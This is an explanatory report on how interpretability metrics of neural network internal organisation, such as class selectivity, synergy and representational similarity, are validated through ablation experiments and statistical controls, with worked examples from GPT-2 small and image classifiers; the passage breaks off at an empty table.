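# Validating interpretability metrics of neural network internal organisation

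## What do these metrics measure, and what would make one valid?

A metric of internal organisation is a number computed from a neural network's weights or activity that is meant to describe how the network's parts are arranged or work together. Many of these metrics come from neuroscience, and others from graph theory and statistics. Researchers use them to argue, for example, that a network divides into modules or that two networks have learned similar things. Almost any such metric returns a value for almost any network, including an untrained one with random weights. Validating a metric means finding out which of its values correspond to something in how the network operates. The most common method is ablation, which involves disabling part of a trained network and measuring how its behaviour changes.

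### The parts of a network

A neural network is a function made up of many simple units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The output is the unit's activation. Activations vary with the input, while weights stay fixed after training. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from earlier ones. In image networks, researchers often count a whole feature map as one unit. A feature map is the output of a single small filter applied at every position in the image. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that grows as these probabilities depart from the correct answer.

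Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the mechanisms inside networks, each layer adds to this list twice:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + feed-forward output

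The attention output is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads. Each head computes how relevant the other available tokens are to the current one and uses this to decide how much information to copy from each. Because the heads' outputs are added together, a researcher can remove one head's contribution without changing the other heads in that layer, though everything downstream then receives a changed input. The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It expands the token's list of numbers into a much larger set of units, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result. Some models replace this block with a set of alternative blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. In this report, "part" means a unit, a head, an expert, a layer or a group of these.

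### Four families of metric

The simplest metrics score single units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used an index of class selectivity, which compares a unit's response to its preferred class of images with its response to all other classes:

class selectivity = (M − R) / (M + R)

M is the unit's mean activation for the class that excites it most, and R is its mean activation across the other classes. The index runs from 0, when the unit's average is the same for every class, to 1, when the unit is active for only one class. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores 0.5. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score.

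Other metrics describe groups of parts. Structural modularity divides the parts into groups and compares the share of connection strength inside the groups with the share expected if connections were placed at random. Two sets of fifty units, densely wired within each set and joined by a handful of connections, score high, while a hundred units all wired equally to one another score near zero.

Metrics of joint activity need recordings over time. They estimate quantities such as synergy, the information available only from several parts jointly, and redundancy, the information that each part carries on its own. Suppose two parts switch on and off at random, and the correct answer is "yes" exactly when they match. Neither part alone gives any information about the answer, but together they determine it, so the information is purely synergistic. If one part just copies the other, any information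 they carry is redundant. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) had language models generate 100 tokens for each of a range of prompts and recorded the strength of every attention head's output at each token. They estimated synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads, then averaged each quantity over all the pairs that included a given head. They ranked the heads on each quantity and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. Heads for which this difference was high clustered in the middle layers, and the same pattern appeared in a model where they scored experts instead of heads.

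The last family compares whole representations. If a researcher shows a thousand images to a network and records one layer, each image becomes a point with one coordinate per unit, and the layer's representation is the resulting cloud of points. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) computes the similarity between every pair of inputs within each cloud, then measures how well the two sets of similarities agree. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for combinations of units in the two clouds that rise and fall together. The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one cloud to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. Measures of this kind typically ignore shifts, uniform scaling and rotation. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) gives a reason, which is that these are very nearly the changes that don't affect how accurately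 information can be decoded from the layer. But a rotation mixes the units together and can turn selective units into unselective ones. Two layers can therefore be identical by CKA and quite different in class selectivity, so checking one family of metrics provides little evidence about another.

### What validity means for such a score

Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality, because nobody can observe those traits directly. They ask whether a test has construct validity, which Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, explain as how accurately it measures the theoretical property it is supposed to measure. Campbell and Fiske argued in 1959 that a measure should correlate with measures of related things and be distinct from measures of different ones. *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey*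 (2026), which recounts this history, adds that validation requires continued testing. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) turns these ideas into a checklist for social measures derived from numerical representations of text. The same requirements apply to metrics of internal organisation.

A valid metric gives stable results. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis with different random seeds, settings and paraphrased inputs. One of their indices divides the spread of results across reasonable settings by the average result. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) measures reliability as how consistent results remain when researchers repeatedly perturb the data. *The Proxy Presumption* calls stability a prerequisite, but a stable metric can still be invalid, just as a broken thermometer that always shows 20 degrees is stable but doesn't measure temperature.

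Measures of the same property should also agree with one another, which psychologists call convergent validity, and measures of selectivity do badly on this test. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several of them to AlexNet, an early image classifier, using 721,536 images that it had classified correctly. One unit counted as a Monarch butterfly detector on a measure called precision, because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most were Monarchs. Its class selectivity was 0.92. Yet those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the set, and 72 Monarchs did not activate the unit at all. At the activation threshold that best separated Monarchs from the rest, more than 99% of the images above it showed something else. That figure is so high largely because Monarchs made up less than 0.2% of the images, so even a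 modest error rate on the others produces far more false positives than hits. The measures still disagree, because precision depends only on the strongest responses and class selectivity only on averages, and neither measures how many Monarchs the unit misses.

Discriminant validity means that a metric does not respond to irrelevant changes. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) cites work in which CKA changed after manipulations that would not affect how similarly two networks behave. A metric can also lack discriminant validity if its score mostly tracks some broader quantity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which checked 56 AI benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity, cautions that a single dimension of general ability may drive results on many of them. A metric of internal organisation could have the same problem if it mainly reflected how active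 a part of the network is.

The bluntest check of this kind uses a network with random weights, which has no learned structure to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses detected responses to social scenes in a dead fish, reports a similar result for a randomly initialised language model. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations for 300 film-review sentences predicted their sentiment with non-trivial accuracy. The paper recommends comparing a trained network's score with that of a randomised copy. The synergy-redundancy rank does well on this comparison. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues followed one model through training and found that the middle-layer pattern was absent at the earliest steps and emerged gradually. The architecture alone therefore does not produce the pattern, but this does not show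 whether the model needs its synergistic heads.

Finally, a valid metric predicts what happens when someone alters the network. Barez and colleagues define the effect of intervening on a part as the network's performance when intact minus its performance with that part's activity replaced. They correlate these effects with the scores of the metric being tested. For metrics of whole representations, *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested whether models whose representations score as further apart also behave more differently. The models differed in training seed, had lost some components of their representations, or faced unfamiliar inputs. The orthogonal Procrustes distance generally followed changes in behaviour more closely than CKA and CCA, which often did poorly.

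### Information present and information used

Prediction under alteration is especially important because a part can contain information that the network never uses. For example, a network with two hidden units might label the goods in a shop as cheap or expensive. Unit A encodes the price and unit B encodes the colour, 1 for red and 0 for blue, but the weight from B to the output is zero. Every red article costs 15 pounds and every blue one costs 5, so the correct label can always be read from unit B. Unit B's class selectivity is (1 − 0) / (1 + 0) = 1, the maximum, while unit A's is only (15 − 5) / (15 + 5) = 0.5. Yet setting B to zero changes no label, while setting A to zero makes the network label every article cheap.

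Researchers run into this problem most often with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. Millière and Buckner compare a successful probe to a device that works out which letters someone has thrown into a pond from the ripples, even though the pond does nothing with that information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found experimentally that networks can encode linguistic properties incidentally, even when their task does not require them. A probe may also detect a different property from the intended one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes for truth that failed on negated sentences and had probably learned something merely correlated with truth. The same work treats the failure of every attempted probe as strong but not conclusive evidence that the information is absent. Barez and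 colleagues are more cautious, because a probe may be too weak to extract information that is present.

All four families are open to the same objection. Each computes its score from weights or recorded activity without changing anything in the network.

### Falsifiable claims and the case for ablation

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that researchers relied too much on methods that build intuition and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They also criticised researchers for being swayed by pictures, quantifying too little and habitually trusting unverified methods.

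Saliency maps highlight the regions of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. When Adebayo and colleagues reset all of a network's parameters, many saliency methods still produced nearly the same map. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector. Since people notice edges too, such maps look convincing whether or not they reflect the network. Methods that compute the "optimal" input for a single unit can also mislead researchers. Such a method may return a plain grey square even when the unit responds most strongly to images of random static.

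Leavitt and Morcos stated one claim in four versions, from weakest to strongest. The first, "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (DNN stands for deep neural network), is too vague for any result to count against it. The second predicts that selective neurons should exist. This can fail, but finding some proves little without a baseline. The third predicts that if selectivity is necessary for accuracy, ablating selective neurons will lower accuracy. The fourth also predicts how much accuracy will fall and on which inputs. For example, ablating neurons selective for curves should hurt accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival hypothesis that networks rely on features spread across many units, in which case removing a combination of units should do more harm than removing single ones.

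The case for ablation as the strongest test rests on the interventionist account of causation that Millière and Buckner adopt. On this account, X directly causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else is held fixed. Unit B in the shop fails this test even though it correlates perfectly with the label. When a network's output changes after an ablation, the change must come from the loss of the part or from the way the experimenter removed it.

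Leavitt and Morcos acknowledged that ablation cannot show whether a network that never learned selective units would have performed just as well, because the rest of the network was trained with the ablated unit present. For the same reason, they wrote, single-unit ablation cannot show that selectivity is sufficient for good performance. This limit fits poorly with their claim that the strongest version of the hypothesis separates necessity from sufficiency, because both of its experiments only remove activity.

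Later critics have extended the demand for falsifiable claims to causal methods. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge that these methods come closer to meeting this demand than visualisations do. But they find that many interventions affect several behaviours at once, or work on one input and fail on a similar one. They also find that several features can appear to drive the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them.

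## How is a metric tested by ablation?

An ablation test compares a metric's score for each part of a trained network with how much performance the network loses when a researcher disables that part. According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025), Newell introduced the term "ablation" for technical systems because even people who build a complex system often don't know what each component contributes. The test's result depends heavily on what the researcher puts in the disabled part's place and on which other parts serve as the comparison.

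### From scores to effects

To fill the second list, the researcher disables one part at a time, leaves the rest of the network as it is and runs a set of test inputs. The causal importance of part i is the change in behaviour, for example

Δ(i) = loss with part i ablated − loss of the intact network

The loss can measure distance from the correct answers or from the intact network's own predictions, which Li and Janson (2024) prefer in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. The choice matters because some ablations improve performance. When Hütten and colleagues disabled some of the weights in an object detector's decoder, one block at a time, its classification score rose by up to 1.3 points. Those blocks have negative importance if the loss is measured against the correct answers, but if it is measured against the network's own predictions, any change increases the loss.

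With both lists complete, the researcher can correlate them. Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores everything but the order of the parts, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd(i)² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of parts and d(i) is the difference between part i's rank by score and its rank by Δ. If four heads rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 by score but 2, 1, 3 and 4 by Δ, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

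The alternative is to look only at the parts with the highest scores:

excess effect = mean Δ of the top-scoring parts − mean Δ of matched controls

A matched control is a randomly chosen set of the same size and, where needed, the same distribution over layers or level of activity. The excess effect over this control can disagree with the rank correlation between the metric and the ablation effects. For example, a metric that picks out the five vital heads in a network but orders the other 139 at random would have a large excess effect and a rank correlation near zero. Results can also differ between ablating the top parts one at a time and all together, because other parts sometimes compensate for a loss.

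### What to put in the part's place

Zero ablation sets the part's activity to zero. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, zero is an arbitrary value to a network, and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. A unit whose activity always lies between 9 and 11 never comes near it. Mean ablation substitutes the part's average activity, in this case about 10. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a head's output into two terms:

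output on this input = average output + deviation on this input

Zero ablation removes both a part's average output and its deviation from that average, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If a part contributes the same amount on every input, mean ablation has no effect, but zero ablation may have a large one. The mean ablations in *Thinking Sparks!* often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The paper's main results use zero ablation, and it treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads "under complete removal".

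Resample ablation replaces the part's activity with its activity on another input, chosen at random. The part does produce such values, but they carry information about the wrong input. In counterfactual ablation, the researcher chooses the other input deliberately, for example by changing only the names in the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". This disturbs the network less, but researchers have to construct suitable pairs of prompts for each task, and the replacement still contains information about the original prompt.

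Noise ablation adds random numbers to the activity, so some of the original information survives. Li and Janson measured the effect of this in the language model GPT-2-XL, on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". They obscured the subject, restored the activity of five neighbouring attention layers at a time, and recorded how much of the correct answer's probability returned. When they used noise to obscure the subject, the best five layers recovered 20.2% and a run of apparently unimportant layers averaged 7.0%. When they used a well-chosen constant instead, the figures were 42.6% and 1.7%.

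Weight ablation changes the network's connections instead of its activity. Hütten and colleagues set between 5% and 50% of the weights in a detector's attention layers to zero, with 100 random draws at each level. At 50%, damage to self-attention in the encoder, which processes the image, lowered the score for locating objects by 39 points. The same damage to self-attention in the decoder had little effect. Testing several levels shows how the effect changes with the amount of damage, and the spread across draws shows how much it depends on which weights are removed.

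Li and Janson argue that most replacements do two things at once. They delete what the part carried about the input, and they also insert something false, which Li and Janson call spoofing. After resample ablation, for instance, a head may signal a name that appears nowhere in the prompt. To isolate the deletion, they use the single constant that does the least harm:

a* = the constant a that minimises average loss when the part outputs a on every input

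No replacement chosen independently of the input does less damage on average than a*, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, each at least as harmful as a*. Any damage beyond what a* causes must therefore come from spoofing. There is no formula for a*, so researchers must search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in networks, starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

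Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, using the task with Mary and John.

| Ablation | What replaces the part's activity | Damage from the best constant, as a share of this method's damage (median part) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
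| Mean | Its average over the task's inputs | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | Its activity on a random input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | The best constant, a* | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | Its activity on the prompt with other names | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median part, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as the best constant. Optimal ablation also came closest to the ranking from counterfactual ablation, but nobody knows the true ranking, so this shows only that the two methods agree. One weakness of the best constant, shared with the mean, is that it can preserve whatever a part contributes equally on every input. Its definition also doesn't require a* to be a value that the part ever produces.

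A metric that passes with one kind of ablation still needs testing with another, because the result can depend on the kind used. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), several gradient-based methods of ranking a model's parts did well when the low-ranked parts received activity from another input, but not nearly as well when those parts received zeros. Some findings do hold under both kinds of ablation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes ablating the 0.1% of a model's neurons with the strongest links to a given domain of tasks. In one domain, mean ablation lowered accuracy by 6.2 points on the domain's own tasks and 0.6 on others, and zero ablation lowered it by 8.5 and 0.7.

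### States the network never produces

An ablation can create an off-distribution state, a pattern of activity that never occurs in normal use. Training adjusts a network only on the states that its training inputs produce, so its response to an off-distribution state may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, constructed a small circuit in which this happens. It receives four numbers, h1 to h4, and assigns an input to class A if three units have a total output above zero. One of these units computes

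max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

and is silent on every natural input. One natural input from class B is (0, 0, 1, 0). Adding the average difference between the two classes turns it into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The silent unit now outputs 0.5 and the other two output nothing. The circuit answers A, as the experimenter hoped, but it does so through a unit that no real member of class A activates.

Zero ablation can have the same effect. In this circuit, h3 equals 1 on every natural input, so it carries no information about the class. But setting h3 to zero on the class-A input (1, 0, 1, 0) makes the silent unit output 1 and raises the total from 0.25 to 1.25. Mean ablation leaves h3 at 1, so it changes nothing.

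Resample ablation, which replaces a unit's activity with its value on another input, can still produce states outside the network's natural activity. Suppose the natural activity of two units fills a disc of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but taking the first unit's value from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, with enough swaps, this happens for nearly every shape that natural activity could fill, the exception being a box aligned with the units' axes. Some of these departures are harmless because later layers ignore the direction in which the activity has moved.

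Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to test whether researchers could detect interventions that worked only because of those pathways. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off revealed which interventions depended on them. Distance from normal activity did not help identify these interventions. On a pronoun task, they tended to lie closer to normal activity than genuine successes did, and distance gave detection scores of 0.21 to 0.46, where guessing would give 0.5. A better detector forces later units back into their normal ranges and measures how much of the answer disappears. Using it on unmodified models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on out-of-range activity.

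This is encouraging for resample and counterfactual ablation, which resemble the interventions Liu and Chen tested. But they did not test zero ablation, and their detector caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every unit stayed within its own range and only the combination was abnormal.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) tests MambaVision-T, an image classifier that combines attention with another type of layer. For each block, it compares mean ablation with a disturbance of exactly the same size in the same place, made by shuffling the ablation's change across the block's channels. If the shuffled version does equal damage, the damage reflects the fragility of that position and not the loss of what the block computed. Ablating one block reduced accuracy on 50,000 images by an average of 0.34 points, and the shuffled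 disturbances did almost the same damage, with an average difference of only 0.016 points. Disturbances of similar relative size reduced accuracy by 0.58 points in one block and 0.08 in another. A metric that predicted ablation effects in this model would therefore mostly be identifying fragile positions.

Other classifiers behave differently. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, the real and shuffled ablations did significantly different amounts of damage in seven of the twelve layers. But shuffling can itself put the network in an unusual state. In DeiT-Small's first layer, it caused a 10.1-point drop, compared with 1.4 points for the real ablation. Kousar and Zia also tried resample ablation on MambaVision-T. It ranked the blocks almost exactly as mean ablation did, with a correlation of 0.96, but tended to do more damage. Fragile positions would produce this pattern, because the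 difference between two random activations has twice the variance of one activation's difference from the mean, which makes the disturbance about √2 times larger.

### An audit of GPT-2 small

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, zeroed each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small in turn and checked the decisions that researchers usually take for granted in such an experiment. In the main task, the model read four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to produce the fourth. The control task was adding two numbers of up to 20.

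Zeroing an attention head's output removes that head only if it is done before the attention block mixes the heads together. Each head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers, and the block combines the numbers from all twelve heads by multiplying them by an output matrix. Existing code that Huang audited zeroed 64 numbers after this multiplication, so it did not remove any one head. For example, suppose a block has two heads that output 3 and 1, and a matrix that returns their sum and their difference. The block's output is (4, 2). Removing the first head correctly gives (1, −1), but zeroing the first number of the output gives (0, 2), which still contains a contribution from the first head. In GPT-2 small, the effects measured by the faulty and correct methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

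Accuracy was also a poor measure of damage. The model got 0.0% of the sums right, so no ablation could lower its score. It got 99.5% of the copying right, but the probability of the correct word could fall a long way before another word became more likely. Huang instead used the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer, measured in nats. A drop of 0.412 nats multiplies the probability by about 0.66.

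Huang split the 200 copying examples in half, chose the five heads with the largest effects on one half, and measured their effects on the other. Using the same examples for both steps would have exaggerated the effects, because heads can rank highly partly by chance. Ablating the chosen heads one at a time worsened predictions by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 nats across 1,000 random draws of five heads. Three of the chosen heads were in the first layer, so Huang made another 1,000 draws that excluded the chosen heads but took the same number from each layer. These averaged 0.051 nats.

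Huang calculated the Monte Carlo p-value, the estimated probability that a random set would do at least as well, from

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of control sets and k is the number of them with an effect at least as large as that of the chosen heads. No control set came that close, so k = 0 and p = 1/1,001, or about 0.001. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the chosen set as one more draw. It also prevents a p-value of exactly zero, which no finite number of draws could justify.

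To test whether the heads were specific to copying, Huang subtracted their effect on arithmetic from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, against an average of 0.011 for random sets, but about 77 of the 1,000 random sets did at least as well (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to reporting one larger run, with 500 examples per task. In that run the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274, although the five heads still had a larger effect on copying than either kind of control. The chosen heads did pass the test in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model. Neither result is strong, because both models fail at arithmetic, so ablation has little arithmetic ability to damage.

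Huang chose heads by their ablation effects, so the audit tests the procedure and not a metric. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, applied similar controls to a metric. They studied models that judge from speech or a transcript whether a speaker is cognitively impaired. They scored each feed-forward unit by how much more often it was active for one group of speakers than for the other, then zeroed the top 0.5% and tested the models on speakers not used to compute the scores. For 7 of the 24 high-scoring sets, ablation shifted the models' judgements significantly more than it did for random sets with the same number of units in each layer. In one of these cases, ablation reversed 88% of the correct judgements that a speaker was healthy, compared with 16% for the random sets.

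A score based on how often units are active tends to select units with unusual activity levels. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the eight strongest sets with units of similar activity, and ablating six of the eight still did more damage than ablating the matched units. The metric can find influential units, but most of the high-scoring sets tested were not influential.

### Predictions that cannot fail

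A metric can also pass because its formula already contains the answer. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tried to predict the effects of mean ablation in a small transformer that keeps track of nested brackets. A common shortcut, attribution patching, needs only the slope of the loss at the part's current activity:

predicted effect = slope × (average activity − current activity)

McCann trained the network from five random seeds. The correlation between predicted and measured effects ranged from −0.632 to 0.585 and was negative for three of the five seeds. The slope predicts the effects poorly because training ends where the loss is nearly flat. If the loss is a² and the current activity a is 0, the slope and the predicted effect are both 0, but moving the activity to 2 raises the loss to 4.

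McCann then switched to integrated gradients, a method that adds up the slopes at many points between the average and the current activity. The correlation rose above 0.9995 for every seed. This was guaranteed, because the slopes along a path add up to the difference in loss between its ends, which here is the mean-ablation effect. In the example, the slope at each point is 2a, and adding them up from 0 to 2 gives exactly 4. McCann calls this a "tautological pass". It confirms that the arithmetic is correct but provides no evidence that anyone has understood the network.

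A more demanding test used integrated gradients in one network to predict effects in another that had started from a different seed, after aligning the two networks' internal coordinates. The correlations were 0.52 to 0.69, well below the 0.99 threshold McCann had set beforehand. Any metric that uses ablations or loss gradients needs a test like this, in which the prediction is not guaranteed to match the measurement. Class selectivity and structural modularity avoid the problem of a guaranteed match because their formulas contain no measure of performance.

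### Watching the results come in

Researchers often look at results as they arrive and stop once they seem convincing, which invalidates ordinary confidence intervals. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts methods from sequential statistics to this situation. The researcher first defines the target as the average of some score over a stated range of inputs and a stated range of interventions. If the score lies between 0 and 1 and the number of tests n is fixed in advance, the observed average has a probability of at least 1 − δ of lying within

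√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true one. With 2,000 tests and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.030.

For a researcher who checks the result after every test, Asiaee replaces δ at test n with 6δ/(π²n²). These smaller error allowances add up to δ over all possible stopping points, so the guarantee holds whenever the researcher stops. This widens the margin, which is 0.070 after 2,000 tests. A more elaborate method that accounts for how much the scores vary reduced it to about 0.005 in GPT-2 small. In that experiment, Asiaee restored the activity of 13 heads on altered prompts and measured how much of the model's normal behaviour returned. The more elaborate method took 102 tests to establish that at least 90% returned, while the simpler method took 1,875. Someone who scans all 144 heads and reports the best one should also divide δ by 144.

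The range of interventions can matter more than the number of tests. Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a digit classifier and compared the result with the original while swapping in activity from other images. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of a swap, but only 69% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee also notes that a precise estimate does not show that the researcher measured the right thing.

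### From correlation to mechanism

Huang ranks causal claims on five levels: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. A metric that uses only recorded activity supports claims at the first two levels. A successful probe shows decodability but not influence. Zhao and colleagues found that probes trained on the activity of random units detected cognitive impairment about as well as probes trained on the high-scoring units, even though ablating random units barely changed the models' own judgements.

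An ablation effect that exceeds matched controls on held-out data reaches the third rung, where Huang places the five copying heads. To reach the fourth, the part must matter more for one task than for others, so the researcher needs to test at least two tasks. Zhao and colleagues have some evidence at this level, since ablating their four most influential sets did not change the models' judgements of a speaker's gender. The fourth rung is the relevant one for any metric of functional specialisation, because a metric that predicts only the general damage an ablation does may be measuring importance instead.

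Ablation alone does not reach the fifth rung, because knowing that a part matters does not reveal what it computes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a standard for claims about what a part computes. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm and matches each of its variables to some of the network's activity. Changing a variable in the algorithm and the matching activity in the network should then lead to corresponding results. For the copying task, the algorithm might store the position of the earlier copy of the latest word, then output the word that follows it. If the researcher changed the stored position in both the algorithm and the network, both should produce the same wrong word.

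Few explanations of trained networks fully meet such requirements. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six published circuits, which are small subnetworks thought to carry out a particular behaviour. They checked whether each circuit preserved the behaviour, whether the behaviour was confined to it and whether it contained any unnecessary parts. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand met these criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

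## Are the most selective units the most important ones?

Class selectivity is the best-studied of the metrics that researchers have checked by ablation. Neuroscientists have long looked for cells that respond to one kind of stimulus, and it is natural to assume that the brain relies on these cells to recognise that stimulus. If artificial networks work the same way, removing the most selective units should reduce performance the most.

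The index, (M − R) / (M + R), compares a unit's mean activation for its preferred class (M) with its mean for the other classes (R). A unit that averages 0.09 on goldfish and 0.01 on everything else scores 0.08/0.10 = 0.8, while a unit that averages 9 on goldfish and 3 on everything else scores 6/12 = 0.5. The first unit is more selective, although its mean activation is only 0.08 higher for goldfish than for other classes, compared with 6 higher for the second. Because the index is a ratio, it does not measure how active a unit is.

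### The first test

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues compared selectivity with causal importance in three image classifiers: a small network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs, which fall into ten classes, and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They set one unit or feature map at a time to zero and measured how much the loss rose on test images. They had also tried mean ablation, but it did more damage than zero ablation in the CIFAR-10 network, the reverse of what Li and Janson later found in GPT-2 small. Units in these image networks output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative, so zero is probably a more typical value for them than for the parts of a language model.

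In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted the damage. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

Depth could explain part of the negative correlation. Selectivity rose with depth in the two larger networks, while ablations did more damage in early layers. Pooling all the layers would therefore give a negative correlation even if selectivity and ablation damage were unrelated within each layer. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation layer by layer, most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship.

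Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activity reveals about the class and can be high for a unit that responds to several classes. They also compared selectivity with the total size of a feature map's weights, which research on shrinking networks had found to predict the effect of removing the map. Selectivity was unrelated to this total in the ImageNet network and negatively related to it in the CIFAR-10 network. A unit's importance was therefore partly predictable from its weights, but not from its selectivity. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) tests whether weight size predicts importance for individual weights. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that methods which explain a network through such units might mislead.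 They cautioned that they had tested selectivity only for classes, not for features such as edges or textures.

### Damage to single classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment but measured accuracy for each class separately. They used two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on either ImageNet or Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Removing an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

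Overall accuracy conceals such losses because every class has the same number of test images, so that

overall drop = sum of the drops in all classes / number of classes

A 23-point drop in accuracy on one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 23/365 = 0.06 points, and small gains in other classes can cancel that. In the three AlexNet layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted, ablating a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. Yet for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, ablation lowered accuracy on some class by more than 10 points.

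These figures for the worst-hit class need a control, because almost any disturbance will change some answers, and a researcher who picks the worst of 365 classes afterwards will always find one that did badly. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed random directions as well as units. If each unit is an axis, a layer's activity is a point in space, and rotating the axes at random gives new axes that each mix all the units. For example, if two units have activity (2, 1) and one of the new axes is (0.8, −0.6), the point's position along that axis is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1. Removing this direction means setting that position to zero by subtracting (0.8, −0.6), which leaves (1.2, 1.6), so both units change. The rotation itself loses no information, because the experimenter can reverse it. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, removing a unit generally hurt its worst-hit class more than removing a random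 direction did.

Selectivity predicted this damage much better. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective units caused smaller drops in overall accuracy, but found that it caused larger drops in the worst-hit class. The selectivity scores also gave some indication of which class would be hit worst. They trained a simple classifier on the scores of units in three copies of AlexNet, then used it to predict the worst-hit class for units in two other copies. It was right for 38% of units, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes.

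### Training a network to be less selective

Because ablation removes units from a network that trained with them present, it cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Nor does a small effect prove that selectivity is useless, since several units may carry the same information. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore controlled selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss:

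loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

Training reduces the loss, so a negative α pushes selectivity down and a positive α pushes it up. Averaging the index within each layer and then across layers kept the large later layers from dominating. The output layer was left out because its units each stand for a class and so have to be selective. Twenty networks were trained for each setting, each from a different random seed.

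| Network and data | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
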